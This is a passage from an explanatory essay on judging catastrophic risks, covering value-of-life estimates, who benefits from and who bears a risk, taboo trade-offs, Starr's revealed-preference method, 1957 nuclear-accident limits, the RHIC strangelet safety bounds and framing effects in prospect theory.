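Economists usually infer the value of a life from smaller everyday choices and put it at between $1.7 million and $7 million. Even at the top of that range, a one-in-a-billion chance of death costs less than a cent.

Distrust of the offer probably does not explain the whole gap. Someone who valued their life at $7 million would have to think the pill had at least a 3 per cent chance of killing them for refusal to make sense. Risk aversion is a better explanation. Blasco and Chichilnisky found a utility curve that combines an ordinary value of life with a refusal to take the pill. On that curve, a coin toss that pays $100 or $200 is worth $149.98, which is a normal valuation. On another curve that fits the refusals, the toss is worth only $110.30, which looks far too cautious.

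Some people refused however small the chance of death became. No such curve can explain this, because the chance of dying eventually becomes too small to matter beside the money. Blasco and Chichilnisky favour a rule that gives the catastrophe a fixed weight regardless of its probability. If a life is worth $3 million, a fixed weight of more than about 7 per cent is enough to make a person refuse at any odds. For these people, the implied value of life depends more on the odds in the question than on how much they value their lives. With a trillion pills instead of a billion, the same refusal would imply $220 quadrillion.

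An examiner can test a ratio by asking what the person would pay to remove the risk, instead of what they would accept to take it. Someone who valued their life at $220 trillion should be willing to pay $220 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. Most people would presumably pay nothing. If so, refusing money to take the risk would reflect something about the offer, perhaps a dislike of being paid to risk one's life, rather than a general rate of exchange between life and money.

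The test also works for public verdicts. Would Kennedy have accepted a one in three chance of war if leaving the missiles in Cuba had carried no risk of war? Would a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent start building superintelligence if nobody else were trying to? Someone who answers no has rejected the simple ratio and must rely on a claim about the baseline, which a critic can investigate.

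### Who benefits, who is exposed and who decides

In the pill experiment, one person decides, takes the risk and keeps the money, which is almost never the case with catastrophic risks. In *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (2007), Hélène Hermansson and Hansson recommend identifying three groups before judging any risk: the people exposed to it, the people who benefit and the people who decide. The examiner can then ask whether those exposed receive a fair share of the benefits, whether they have the relevant information and a say in the decision, and whether the decision-makers profit from a risk that others bear.

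A single ratio of total benefit to total harm doesn't show who receives the benefits and who bears the harms. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh the total harm to health, although the neighbours bear all the harm and receive few of the benefits. Suppose that a million people elsewhere each gain 10 units of utility from the factory, while each of 100,000 neighbours gains 1 unit but runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 5,000. The expected total gain is about 9.6 million units, but each neighbour has an expected loss of about 4 units.

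Hansson proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The advantage can come from the wider system, in which each person endangers others a little and gains from being allowed to do so. If each risk had to benefit everyone exposed to it, nearly all traffic would be banned, because a pedestrian gets nothing from a stranger's car journey. Hansson also requires the system to be equitable, because a society could expose its poorest workers to great dangers and still leave them slightly better off than they would be outside it.

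| Case | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pill | The person who takes it | The same person | The same person |
| The atomic bomb project | The Allies and people under Nazi rule | Everyone, if the air could ignite | A few officials and scientists |
| Nuclear deterrence | Mainly people now living in nuclear states and their allies | Everyone, including later generations | The governments of nuclear states |
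| Advanced AI | Owners and staff first, and possibly everyone later | Everyone | Companies, within whatever limits governments set |

Rendall, citing Lackey, observes that non-aligned countries would suffer the side effects of a nuclear war without having gained from deterrence. Later generations are in a worse position still, since nobody can ask for their consent or compensate them. With AI, an executive and a bus driver would lose equally from extinction but might gain very unequally from success, so a risk that is worthwhile for one may not be for the other. None of this proves that the risks are unacceptable. Hansson's rule is demanding, and it's unclear what an equitable system would look like when the possible loss is everyone's life. But the rule entitles the people exposed to reasons that concern them, and a favourable total doesn't provide those reasons.

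### Why decision-makers leave the trade-off unstated

Officials hardly ever publish the ratio, even though the arithmetic is simple. The psychologist Philip Tetlock offers an explanation. People treat some values, such as human life, as sacred, and feel that it is corrupt even to consider trading them for money. Tetlock calls such an exchange a taboo trade-off. He calls a choice between two sacred values, such as one life and another, a tragic trade-off, which people find painful but legitimate.

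In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested the difference. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay a million dollars for a transplant to save a boy called Johnny or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. Although decision theory recommends careful weighing, they also thought less of him if he deliberated at length before saving Johnny than if he decided quickly. When the choice was between Johnny and another sick boy, they thought better of him for taking his time.

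An official who announced that extinction was 333,000 times as bad as some benefit was good would be doing this kind of weighing in public. It is safer to call the risk negligible, which suggests that there was nothing to weigh, or to describe the choice as tragic. Compton reportedly presented a tragic choice when he contrasted Nazi slavery with the end of mankind. The claim that a less responsible company would build AI anyway also makes the choice tragic, because it sets lives against lives instead of lives against profit. Either description may be accurate, but because both are appealing, the examiner has reason to check them, and especially to ask whether money or prestige belongs among the benefits too.

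The reaction to Hubinger fits Tetlock's account. Hubinger stated a probability openly and kept his job, and Axios reports that many people took his post for a public relations blunder or a marketing ploy. Officials who see such reactions learn to say less. Still, an experiment about an imaginary hospital cannot show why a particular official kept quiet. Wartime secrecy is enough to explain the silence at Los Alamos, and many decision-makers have probably never worked out the ratio.

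Some people would also deny that they make any such trade-off, because they hold that no quantity of ordinary benefits can make up for the loss of humanity, and would regard the question as a mistake. An examiner can ask them, without disputing this view, what they would do about a risk that no available option removes. If they would accept a slightly higher chance of extinction to spare many people from poverty or disease, they do trade one against the other. If they would not, the formula gives no ceiling, and their position commits them to opposing every activity that adds to the danger, however slightly.

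## Checking comparisons with other accepted risks

Officials can avoid stating a trade-off by comparing a new risk with one that people already live with. They may argue that if the public lives with earthquakes and asteroids, it should also accept a smaller risk from a weapon or an experiment. The comparison supports this conclusion only if the existing risk is itself acceptable and resembles the new one in the ways that matter. Critics can also use comparisons to show that a supposedly small risk is far larger than the risks regulators allow elsewhere.

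### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, turned such comparisons into a method, the revealed-preference reasoning behind bootstrapping. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances between technology's benefits and its accidents "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, accident statistics should show what balance people want. Otway and Cohen (1975) explain in *Revealed Preferences* that Starr assumed both that national accident records show consistent patterns of deaths and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future.

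Starr estimated the risks and benefits of several activities and drew three tentative conclusions:

- The risk that people accept rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.
- People accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them.
- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for judging other risks.

If the cube law were true, an activity with twice the benefit could carry eight times the risk. But when Otway and Cohen reran the analysis on the same data, they could not confirm it. Some of the evidence came from mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the wage. However, most of a miner's wage pays for the work rather than the danger. Once Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the relationship was close to a straight line.

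The subtraction matters so much because it can change which law the data fit. In a made-up case, one mine pays $2.50 an hour, and another pays $3 and has an accident rate 73 per cent higher. The full wage is 20 per cent higher at the second mine, so the accident rate rises with the cube of the wage. But the part of the wage above $2 is twice as large there, so the accident rate rises slightly less than in proportion to that part.

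The other results were no more reliable. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8 instead of 3. Starr's line for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, and the other three points alone gave a sixth-power law. The new voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so there was no fixed 1,000-fold gap between them. It is also debatable whether driving and flying are involuntary.

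The estimates of benefit were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen suggested another method, based on the industry's output, that gave only about $100. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000. Starr had also compared accepted risks with the death rate from disease, noting that more people travelled by car as cars became safer, until the risk levelled off near that rate. But while car use rose about sevenfold, disposable income rose about fourfold, so many people may simply have become able to afford a car. Starr had attached caveats to all these results, and Otway and Cohen mainly objected to other writers quoting the results almost as laws of behaviour.

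Better statistics would still leave a gap in the argument. Written out, with square brackets around the premises that usually go unstated, it runs:

1. People have lived for years with a risk of this size from another source.
2. [They would have reduced or rejected that risk if they had found it unacceptable.]
3. [The new risk resembles the old one in every way that matters.]
4. Therefore, the new risk is acceptable.

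The second premise takes the argument from "accepted" to "acceptable", so it holds only if people knew about the risk and could have avoided it. Otway and Cohen point out that accident records show how large a risk was, but not how large people believed it to be. People may also have taken the risk for prestige or another social reason, with little thought of physical danger. The premise is most plausible for technologies such as cars, where frequent accidents give people many chances to make corrections.

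### Nuclear accidents as natural disasters

The US Army had applied a similar argument to nuclear weapons in 1955, 14 years before Starr's paper, when its Office of Special Weapons Development studied how often the country could tolerate an accidental nuclear explosion. That study appears to be unavailable, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project described it in a 1957 report, *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained this report through a freedom of information request and discussed the Army's limits in his 2013 book *Command and Control*.

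The Army's analysts listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years. They gave each an equivalent nuclear yield, based on the deaths and property damage it had caused, and plotted how often disasters of each size happened. Since the nation had survived these disasters, they inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. For peacetime, they set the limits at about a tenth of the natural rate.

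| Yield | Acceptable accidents per year | Hellman's scaling from the first row | Natural disasters of that size in 50 years, at ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005 |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 21,500 | 0.025 |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 4,600 | 0.15 |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 1 in 215 | 4 |
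| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 1 in 46 | 25 |

The third column comes from *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, in which Martin Hellman of Stanford University tried to reconstruct the limits. In a simple model, the volume that an explosion affects is proportional to its yield, so the radius of destruction grows as the cube root of the yield, and the area destroyed grows as the two-thirds power. If deaths are proportional to area, a weapon with ten times the yield kills 10^(2/3), or about 4.64, times as many people. Its acceptable probability of detonation must then be 4.64 times lower to keep the expected number of deaths the same.

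This model comes close to the Army's limits for the largest weapons but gives less than half the limit for the smallest. Hellman attributes the differences to slightly sloppy calculation. They could also arise because the Army drew its curve from actual disasters, which need not follow a simple scaling law.

The last column shows a more serious weakness. At the natural rate, 50 years of records would contain about 25 disasters equivalent to the smallest weapons, one equivalent to a weapon of 10 to 100 kilotons, and probably none equivalent to anything larger. The Army almost certainly had to extend its curve well beyond its evidence to set limits for the most destructive weapons.

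Hellman also worked out how many deaths the first limit implied. He supposed that the Army would let accidents kill as many Americans, on average, as natural disasters did, which he put at about 500 a year. A chance of 1 in 100,000 gives that average only if each explosion kills

500 × 100,000 = 50 million people,

or about a third of the population at the time. Hellman finds this figure ridiculously high and suspects more sloppy work.

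However, much of the excess comes from his own assumption. The peacetime limits were about a tenth of the natural rate, so the matching average is 50 deaths a year, which implies 5 million deaths per explosion. Dividing those 50 deaths equally among the six yield ranges would further reduce the figure to about 830,000. An examiner should therefore be cautious about claiming that the Army believed one bomb would kill a third of the country.

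The 1957 report also gives the "assurance" that no accident will happen, which ranges from 0.99 for the largest weapons to 0.60 for the smallest. It does not state the period next to these figures. Hellman's colleague Richard Duda worked out that it was ten years. If accidents happen independently at an average rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of none in ten years is

e^(−0.05 × 10) ≈ 0.61,

which matches the last entry. Ten years is also the average life that the report assumes for a weapon in the stockpile. Hellman and Duda think this is far too short a period for such an assurance. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project itself thought 0.60 too low and proposed a stricter limit for the smallest weapons.

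The Project then turned the national limits into limits for each weapon, multiplying the acceptable number of accidents per year by the weapon's life in years and dividing by the number of weapons. With 1,000 weapons above 10 megatons, for example, each would be allowed a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding accidentally during its ten years in the stockpile. But the Project could not tell whether real weapons met such a standard, because the available estimates covered only accidents caused by failed components. The Project guessed that human error would cause ten times as many.

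### Would the public see an act of nature?

The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project called the Army's figures debatable and published its own report only to exchange ideas, without endorsing the conclusions. It doubted that people would treat a nuclear accident like an earthquake or a flood. People tend to see natural disasters as "tragic but unavoidable", but they would probably blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident. The Project worried that the resulting political pressure would hamper weapons programmes.

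It presented this as a problem of public reaction, but people have good reason to make the distinction. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, but a government can build fewer weapons or store them more safely, so tolerating the risk of earthquakes does not imply accepting the risk from weapons.

The Project also listed consequences that a natural disaster would not have. An enemy might exploit the confusion after an accident to start a war, or American commanders might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. The resulting war could kill far more people than the explosion, but the Army's comparison included only the damage from a single weapon.

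The original comparison also left out the benefits of the weapons, but the Project later used those benefits to justify a larger risk. For weapons kept ready for use, it suggested allowing the full natural-disaster rate, about ten times the ordinary peacetime limit, because the country had to be able to retaliate. Whether the ability to retaliate justifies the larger risk doesn't depend on the rate of natural disasters.

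Hellman does not necessarily accept the comparison with natural disasters, but he applies it to the failure of nuclear deterrence. If an all-out nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, an average of 500 deaths a year allows a probability of

500/100,000,000 = 1 in 200,000 a year.

In a summary for the Federation of American Scientists, he writes that his preliminary analysis puts the actual risk at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times. When he asks people how long deterrence will last before it fails, nearly all think 10 years is too short and 1,000 years too long. That leaves about 100 years, or a risk 2,000 times the limit. For a nuclear terrorist attack that kills 100,000 Americans, the limit is 0.5 per cent a year, while the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that the risk was 10 to 20 per cent. All these estimates are subjective, but they would have to be too high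 by a very large factor for the risks to meet the standard.

A defender of the Army's method could reply that Hellman has changed the argument. The Army inferred that the nation could survive accidents because it had survived natural disasters, and did not explicitly match expected deaths. This reply avoids Hellman's result, but the Army's reasoning would then provide no acceptable rate for nuclear war, because the United States has never survived a disaster that killed 100 million of its people.

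### A bound is not an estimate

The dispute over Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) shows how comparison can count against a verdict. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the alarm to 1999, when people feared the collider might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that danger but called the production of strangelets a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". Although he thought a strangelet disaster implausible, questions about the collider's safety spread through the media.

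Two groups of physicists then looked for evidence in nature. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the Moon might fly on at nearly the speed of light and break up. RHIC's beams would meet head-on, so a strangelet made there might be slow enough to survive. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, which can also produce slow strangelets. These would end up inside new stars and destroy them, probably in explosions resembling supernovae.

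A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be rare. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making one at RHIC was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (2 in 100 million) over the ten years Brookhaven planned to run the machine.

Kent stresses that this figure is an upper bound on the risk. Given certain assumptions, a larger risk would conflict with what astronomers see. The actual risk could be lower, or even zero, and Kent accepts that it is zero if current theory is right.

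Even so, he argues that anyone who relies on a bound alone must judge it as if it were the true risk. Suppose a test shows only that a glass of water contains less than 1 milligram of a poison. The glass may well contain none, but if 1 milligram could kill, the test alone does not justify drinking the water. Other evidence might, such as knowing where the water came from. Similarly, a weak bound can be part of a sound safety case if physicists also have strong theoretical arguments.

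Kent then multiplies the bound by the world population of the time:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

He asks whether the US government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people, perhaps through radiation. He thinks it plainly would not, and guesses that most people would set the limit at about ten deaths or fewer. If so, a risk equal to the bound is also unacceptable, provided that a gamble is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to its average loss, and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one.

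Kent multiplies the bound by the world's population to test whether the bound alone is reassuring, which is a legitimate use of the calculation. Álvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd". His objection would be right if the result were presented as a forecast, because the true risk may be zero.

Kent's example does not depend on knowing who would die, so it can be adapted to answer the objection that knowingly killing 120 people is worse than taking a remote chance with everyone's lives. If RHIC gave each of 6 billion people a separate 1 in 50 million chance of dying, roughly 120 people would almost certainly die, though nobody could say who. It is still hard to imagine a government approving this for a physics experiment.

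### The withdrawn assurances

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent points out that this is a mistake. At the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the average number of catastrophes in 500 million years is one, so the bound allows a chance of up to about 63 per cent that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time.

Brookhaven's own panel made a similar mistake. In the first version of its report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival to calculate several bounds on the risk. The most cautious was about 1 in 10,000, which they described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

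In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how they might have gone wrong. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been e^(−10,000), practically zero. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets would have been one, and the Moon's chance of surviving e^(−1), or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

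The same arithmetic affects all the panel's lunar bounds. A risk can be excluded at the 95 per cent level only if it would have left the Moon at most a 5 per cent chance of surviving, which requires about three expected strangelets instead of one. At that level, each bound would be about three times as high.

After Kent criticised these statements, Jaffe and colleagues removed them. They also refined the calculation, which made the bounds ten times tighter. Over ten years, the bounds now ranged from about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the most favourable assumptions to 10⁻⁵ on the most cautious, or from 0.12 to 60,000 expected deaths. The revised version states that the panel does not try to decide what upper limit is acceptable or to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity.

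They nevertheless concluded that physics excludes a dangerous event "beyond any reasonable level of concern". A disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, and if small lumps of it lasted long enough to be dangerous, carried a negative charge and could be made by the collider. Experts consider each condition unlikely. Kent had himself pointed out, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that flaws in the bounds do not affect these theoretical arguments.

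Kent thinks it may be defensible to rely on theory alone, but the public had heard a different argument. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version. An examiner who finds that a premise has been withdrawn should check whether anyone has reconsidered the judgement that depended on it.

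### Applying a radiation rule to the end of the world

Neither Brookhaven nor the physicists who defended the bounds had compared them with safety standards for other hazards, so Kent did. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and operators had to keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. These limits protected the people most exposed, typically between a few and a few hundred, and an accident would usually kill fewer than ten.

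Kent reads this as forbidding a risk of more than one in a million a year of killing about five people. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by 6 billion gives the matching limit for a disaster that kills everyone:

5 × 10⁻⁶/(6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Kent thinks the limit on acceptable risk should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, because people are especially averse to large disasters. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year is about 2 million times 10⁻¹⁵.

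Counting future lives lowers the limit further. If 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, the total would be

10¹⁰ × 10⁹/10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

This is roughly 10 million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent offers this as a crude starting point for debate. He finds some support in the Board's rule that future people should get at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule is about protecting future people from radiation and does not settle whether the loss of people who would never exist counts as a harm, so the step to 10⁻²² needs a separate argument.

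The step to 10⁻¹⁵ is also open to challenge. If the Board meant to limit the risk to each individual, RHIC easily meets the limit, because 2 × 10⁻⁹ is 500 times lower than 10⁻⁶. Kent gets a much stricter result by applying the rule to the total number of deaths. The Board had little reason to choose between these readings when it wrote rules for accidents that would kill a few people. But the individual reading would permit a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, or 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent reasonably thinks that no radiation regulator would approve that.

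Kent also answers several general objections, one of which is that he counts the experiment's risks but not its benefits. He accepts this in part, since the chance that RHIC would contribute to a discovery that saved many lives could exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But he argues that the question about 120 certain deaths already included the benefits, because people would refuse to accept those deaths even knowing what RHIC might discover. He adds that benefits can show that a risk is worth taking but never that it is negligible, which is what Brookhaven's defenders had called it.

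Others object that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent replies that nobody has shown this, and that further theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably. He would reconsider the limits if they proved impossible to apply consistently. His reply is more convincing for a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ than for one of 10⁻²². Further research can lower a bound, but the chance of an undetected flaw in the argument behind it would remain far above 10⁻²², so a limit that low could amount to a ban.

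A third objection is that people value many things besides survival and happily take risks for pleasure, so humanity as a whole might reasonably do the same. Kent agrees that this is arguable. He counts lives because most people strongly value them, and he knows of no other basis for a policy on extinction that has similar agreement.

### "We already face larger risks"

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and the impact might wipe out humanity. Kent puts this risk of extinction at 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the asteroid test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a stricter version, far below that.

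RHIC would not have passed the test on Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is slightly above the threshold. It also would not have passed on the panel's most cautious bound, which is 10⁻⁵ over ten years, or 10⁻⁶ a year. Only the panel's most favourable bound, 2 × 10⁻¹² a year, is clearly below the threshold.

Kent rejects the reasoning behind the test, which he calls the argument of dominant risk, though he acknowledges that many thoughtful people find it reasonable. The fact that everyone alive today will very probably die within 120 years would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. The asteroid danger may also be avoidable, because scientists are studying ways to prevent an impact.

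The break-even formula supports Kent. Subtracting the baseline risk q from the limit on the total risk gives the amount that a new activity may add:

(B + qL)/(B + L) − q = (1 − q) × B/(B + L).

An asteroid risk of 10⁻⁹ therefore shrinks the allowance by only one part in a billion. For someone who maximises expected utility, a larger existing risk does not make a new one more acceptable. Existing risk matters only if it is so high that humanity probably has little future to lose, or if the new activity would reduce it.

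Comparisons with existing risks can still help set priorities. If preventing an asteroid impact would remove more danger per dollar than making a collider safer, a government should probably spend its next dollar on asteroids. But having a reason to reduce the larger risk first does not justify adding the smaller one.

### What makes a comparison fair

The three comparisons differ in more than the size of the risk. The table applies five tests of a fair comparison to each.

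| Test | Nuclear accidents and natural disasters | RHIC and asteroids | RHIC and nuclear waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the benefits similar? | No. The weapons may deter an attack, but a disaster brings no benefit | No. RHIC produces knowledge, but an asteroid brings no benefit | Only loosely. Both risks result from useful activities |
| Are the same people exposed? | Partly. Weapons endanger people near bases and transport routes most | Yes. Everyone is exposed to both | No. A waste site mainly endangers a small group |
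| Did they consent? | No, though voters have some control over weapons | No | Not individually, though a public body sets the limits for waste |
| Are the deaths independent? | Not within one event, but most natural disasters are small | No. Either event could kill everyone | No. A waste accident would kill a few people together, and RHIC could kill everyone |
| Did anyone justify the older risk? | No. Nobody chose it | No. Nobody chose it | Yes. The Board published a policy |

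A comparison that fails a test may still support its conclusion, because the difference between the risks can strengthen the argument. If people refuse a voluntary risk that brings them large benefits, they have even more reason to refuse an equal risk imposed on them for a smaller benefit. A comparison misleads when its conclusion depends on ignoring the difference. For example, an official might defend a danger to people who have no choice by citing the risks that mountaineers choose. Otway and Cohen agree that personal control affects how much risk people accept, although they reject Starr's figure of 1,000.

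Whether deaths occur independently matters, but average death tolls do not show it, as in the comparison with lightning. Natural disasters that kill 500 Americans a year would kill about 50,000 over a century. An annual chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing 50 million people has the same average, but it leaves a 99.9 per cent chance of no deaths in the century and a 0.1 per cent chance of 50 million deaths at once.

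Even a comparison that passes all five tests shows only that two judgements conflict, and either could be wrong. Someone who accepts all of Kent's arithmetic could conclude that Britain's rules for nuclear waste were too strict, rather than that the case for RHIC was too weak. To choose between them, the examiner has to ask why the Board set its limit and whether those reasons also apply to a collider.

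## Testing whether the framing changes the verdict

Kent restated a bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk of a collider catastrophe as 120 expected deaths, which made the same risk sound unacceptable instead of negligible. Framing is the way someone describes a choice, including its units, time span, reference point and list of options. When a new framing reverses a verdict, the examiner has to find out whether the new description added something relevant or just sounded different.

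### Equivalent descriptions and selective ones

In equivalence framing, two descriptions are logically equivalent, so whenever one is true, the other is too. For example, a vaccine can be described as protecting 95 of every 100 people or as leaving 5 of every 100 unprotected. In emphasis framing, the descriptions emphasize different aspects, options or reference points. An official can call a reactor a source of clean electricity or a source of radioactive waste, and both may be true even though neither follows from the other.

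Redescribing a risk in equivalent terms changes none of its outcomes or probabilities, so it gives nobody a reason to change their verdict. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman call this principle invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and consider it so basic that theories of choice usually assume it without stating it. If people violate it, whoever drafts the briefing can influence the decision. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out elsewhere that a presidential adviser could do this without distorting or suppressing any information.

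Grüne-Yanoff (2016) argues in *Framing* that logical equivalence is still not quite the right test. He describes an experiment by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, who put a full glass of water and an empty one on a table. They asked participants to pour half the water into the empty glass, then move the "half-empty" glass to the edge of the table. Most moved the glass that had been full. "Half-empty" and "half-full" are logically equivalent, but participants learned something about the glass's history from the choice of words. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that a rational person may respond differently to equivalent descriptions if they convey different relevant information. He adds that nobody has found a generally accepted way to decide what counts as relevant.

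Emphasis framing can legitimately change a verdict by drawing attention to an overlooked fact. A minister who approved a reactor without considering the waste has good reason to reconsider. *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022) goes further and argues that some framing effects are rational. In one of its examples, Agamemnon can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. He knows that both descriptions fit the same act, but each gives him a different reason. Nuclear deterrence can likewise be described as both defending an ally and gambling with the lives of bystanders. A government may find both descriptions compelling, but it still has to consider them together to reach a verdict.

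### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981) reports the best-known experiment on equivalence framing. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

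| Description | Certain result | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

On the natural reading, the programmes in each column are identical. Yet most people chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

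The effect has replicated well, though it is usually smaller. In the original experiment, the share choosing the certain result differed by 50 percentage points between the two descriptions. When Anton Kühberger and colleagues combined more than 40 studies of similar problems in 1999, the shares were 63 and 41 per cent, a difference of 22 points. In 2022 Michael DeKay and colleagues varied the numbers, the probabilities and the stakes, which included money, animals and crops as well as human lives, and found an average difference of about 26 points. Other kinds of framing experiment produce an effect less reliably. Grüne-Yanoff cites an earlier review by Kühberger in which 4 of 10 experimental designs produced no effect.

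Some critics deny that the participants were inconsistent, because the participants may not have understood the descriptions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what will happen to the other 400. When researchers spelled out the certain option in full, the framing effect disappeared. Participants may also have taken the incomplete wording as a hint about which programme the experimenters recommended.

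This objection is weaker against a study of lung cancer treatments described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper. The study gave results for every 100 patients, so a reader told that 90 survived surgery could hardly doubt that 10 had died. Even so, 18 per cent preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival figures, compared with 44 per cent when they read death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. Readers may still have taken the wording as an implicit recommendation, but incomplete information can't explain the whole effect. An examiner should therefore state both the deaths and the survivors before calling anyone's verdict inconsistent.

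### Reference points, losses and small probabilities

Tversky and Kahneman explain these reversals with prospect theory, which describes how people choose and makes no claim about how they should. In this theory, a choice that brings x with probability p and y with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing, has the value

w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y).

The function v measures each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually the status quo or what the person expected. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the value of a gain is its size raised to the power 0.88. Saving 600 people is then worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. If the same power applies to deaths, a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is slightly less bad than 400 certain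 deaths.

Losses also matter more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. The 1992 estimate was 2.25 times as much. For a catastrophic risk, the effect of loss aversion depends on where the reference point lies. Take an option that gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and leave the weighting of probabilities aside. If the reference point is the safe baseline, success is a gain, and a person accepts the option when

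(1 − p) × 1 ≥ p × 2.25 × 1,000^0.88, or p ≤ about 1 in 983.

Now suppose that the person already counts on success. Stopping becomes a certain loss of 1, and catastrophe a loss of 1,001. The condition is then

2.25 × 1 ≥ p × 2.25 × 1,001^0.88, or p ≤ about 1 in 437.

The acceptable risk more than doubles, although the options are the same and expected utility gives 1 in 1,001 in both cases. A team that has promised a result by a certain date may be in the second position, so the examiner should ask what its members regarded as normal before they considered the danger. The exact figures are not very reliable, because Tversky and Kahneman warn that their usual value curve may not apply to ruinous losses.

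The function w gives each probability a decision weight. People tend to give low probabilities too much weight, which would make them more cautious about catastrophe. But Tversky and Kahneman say that the function behaves erratically near zero, so the theory does not predict whether someone will exaggerate a one in a million chance or ignore it. The weights also change too little from one small probability to another. A committee may therefore see little difference between risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, although the expected loss differs tenfold.

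People give extra weight to outcomes that seem certain, whether good or bad. In one study by Tversky and Kahneman, most participants preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75. But they preferred a 10 per cent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 per cent chance of losing 100. Tversky and Kahneman then told people there was a 10 per cent chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and that lives were at risk only if it did. The overall probabilities were still 8 and 10 per cent, but people chose as they had when the loss of 75 lives was certain. Reports on catastrophic risk often describe dangers in stages, such as the chance of an accident and then the chance that containment fails. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages guards against this mistake.

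### The restatement test

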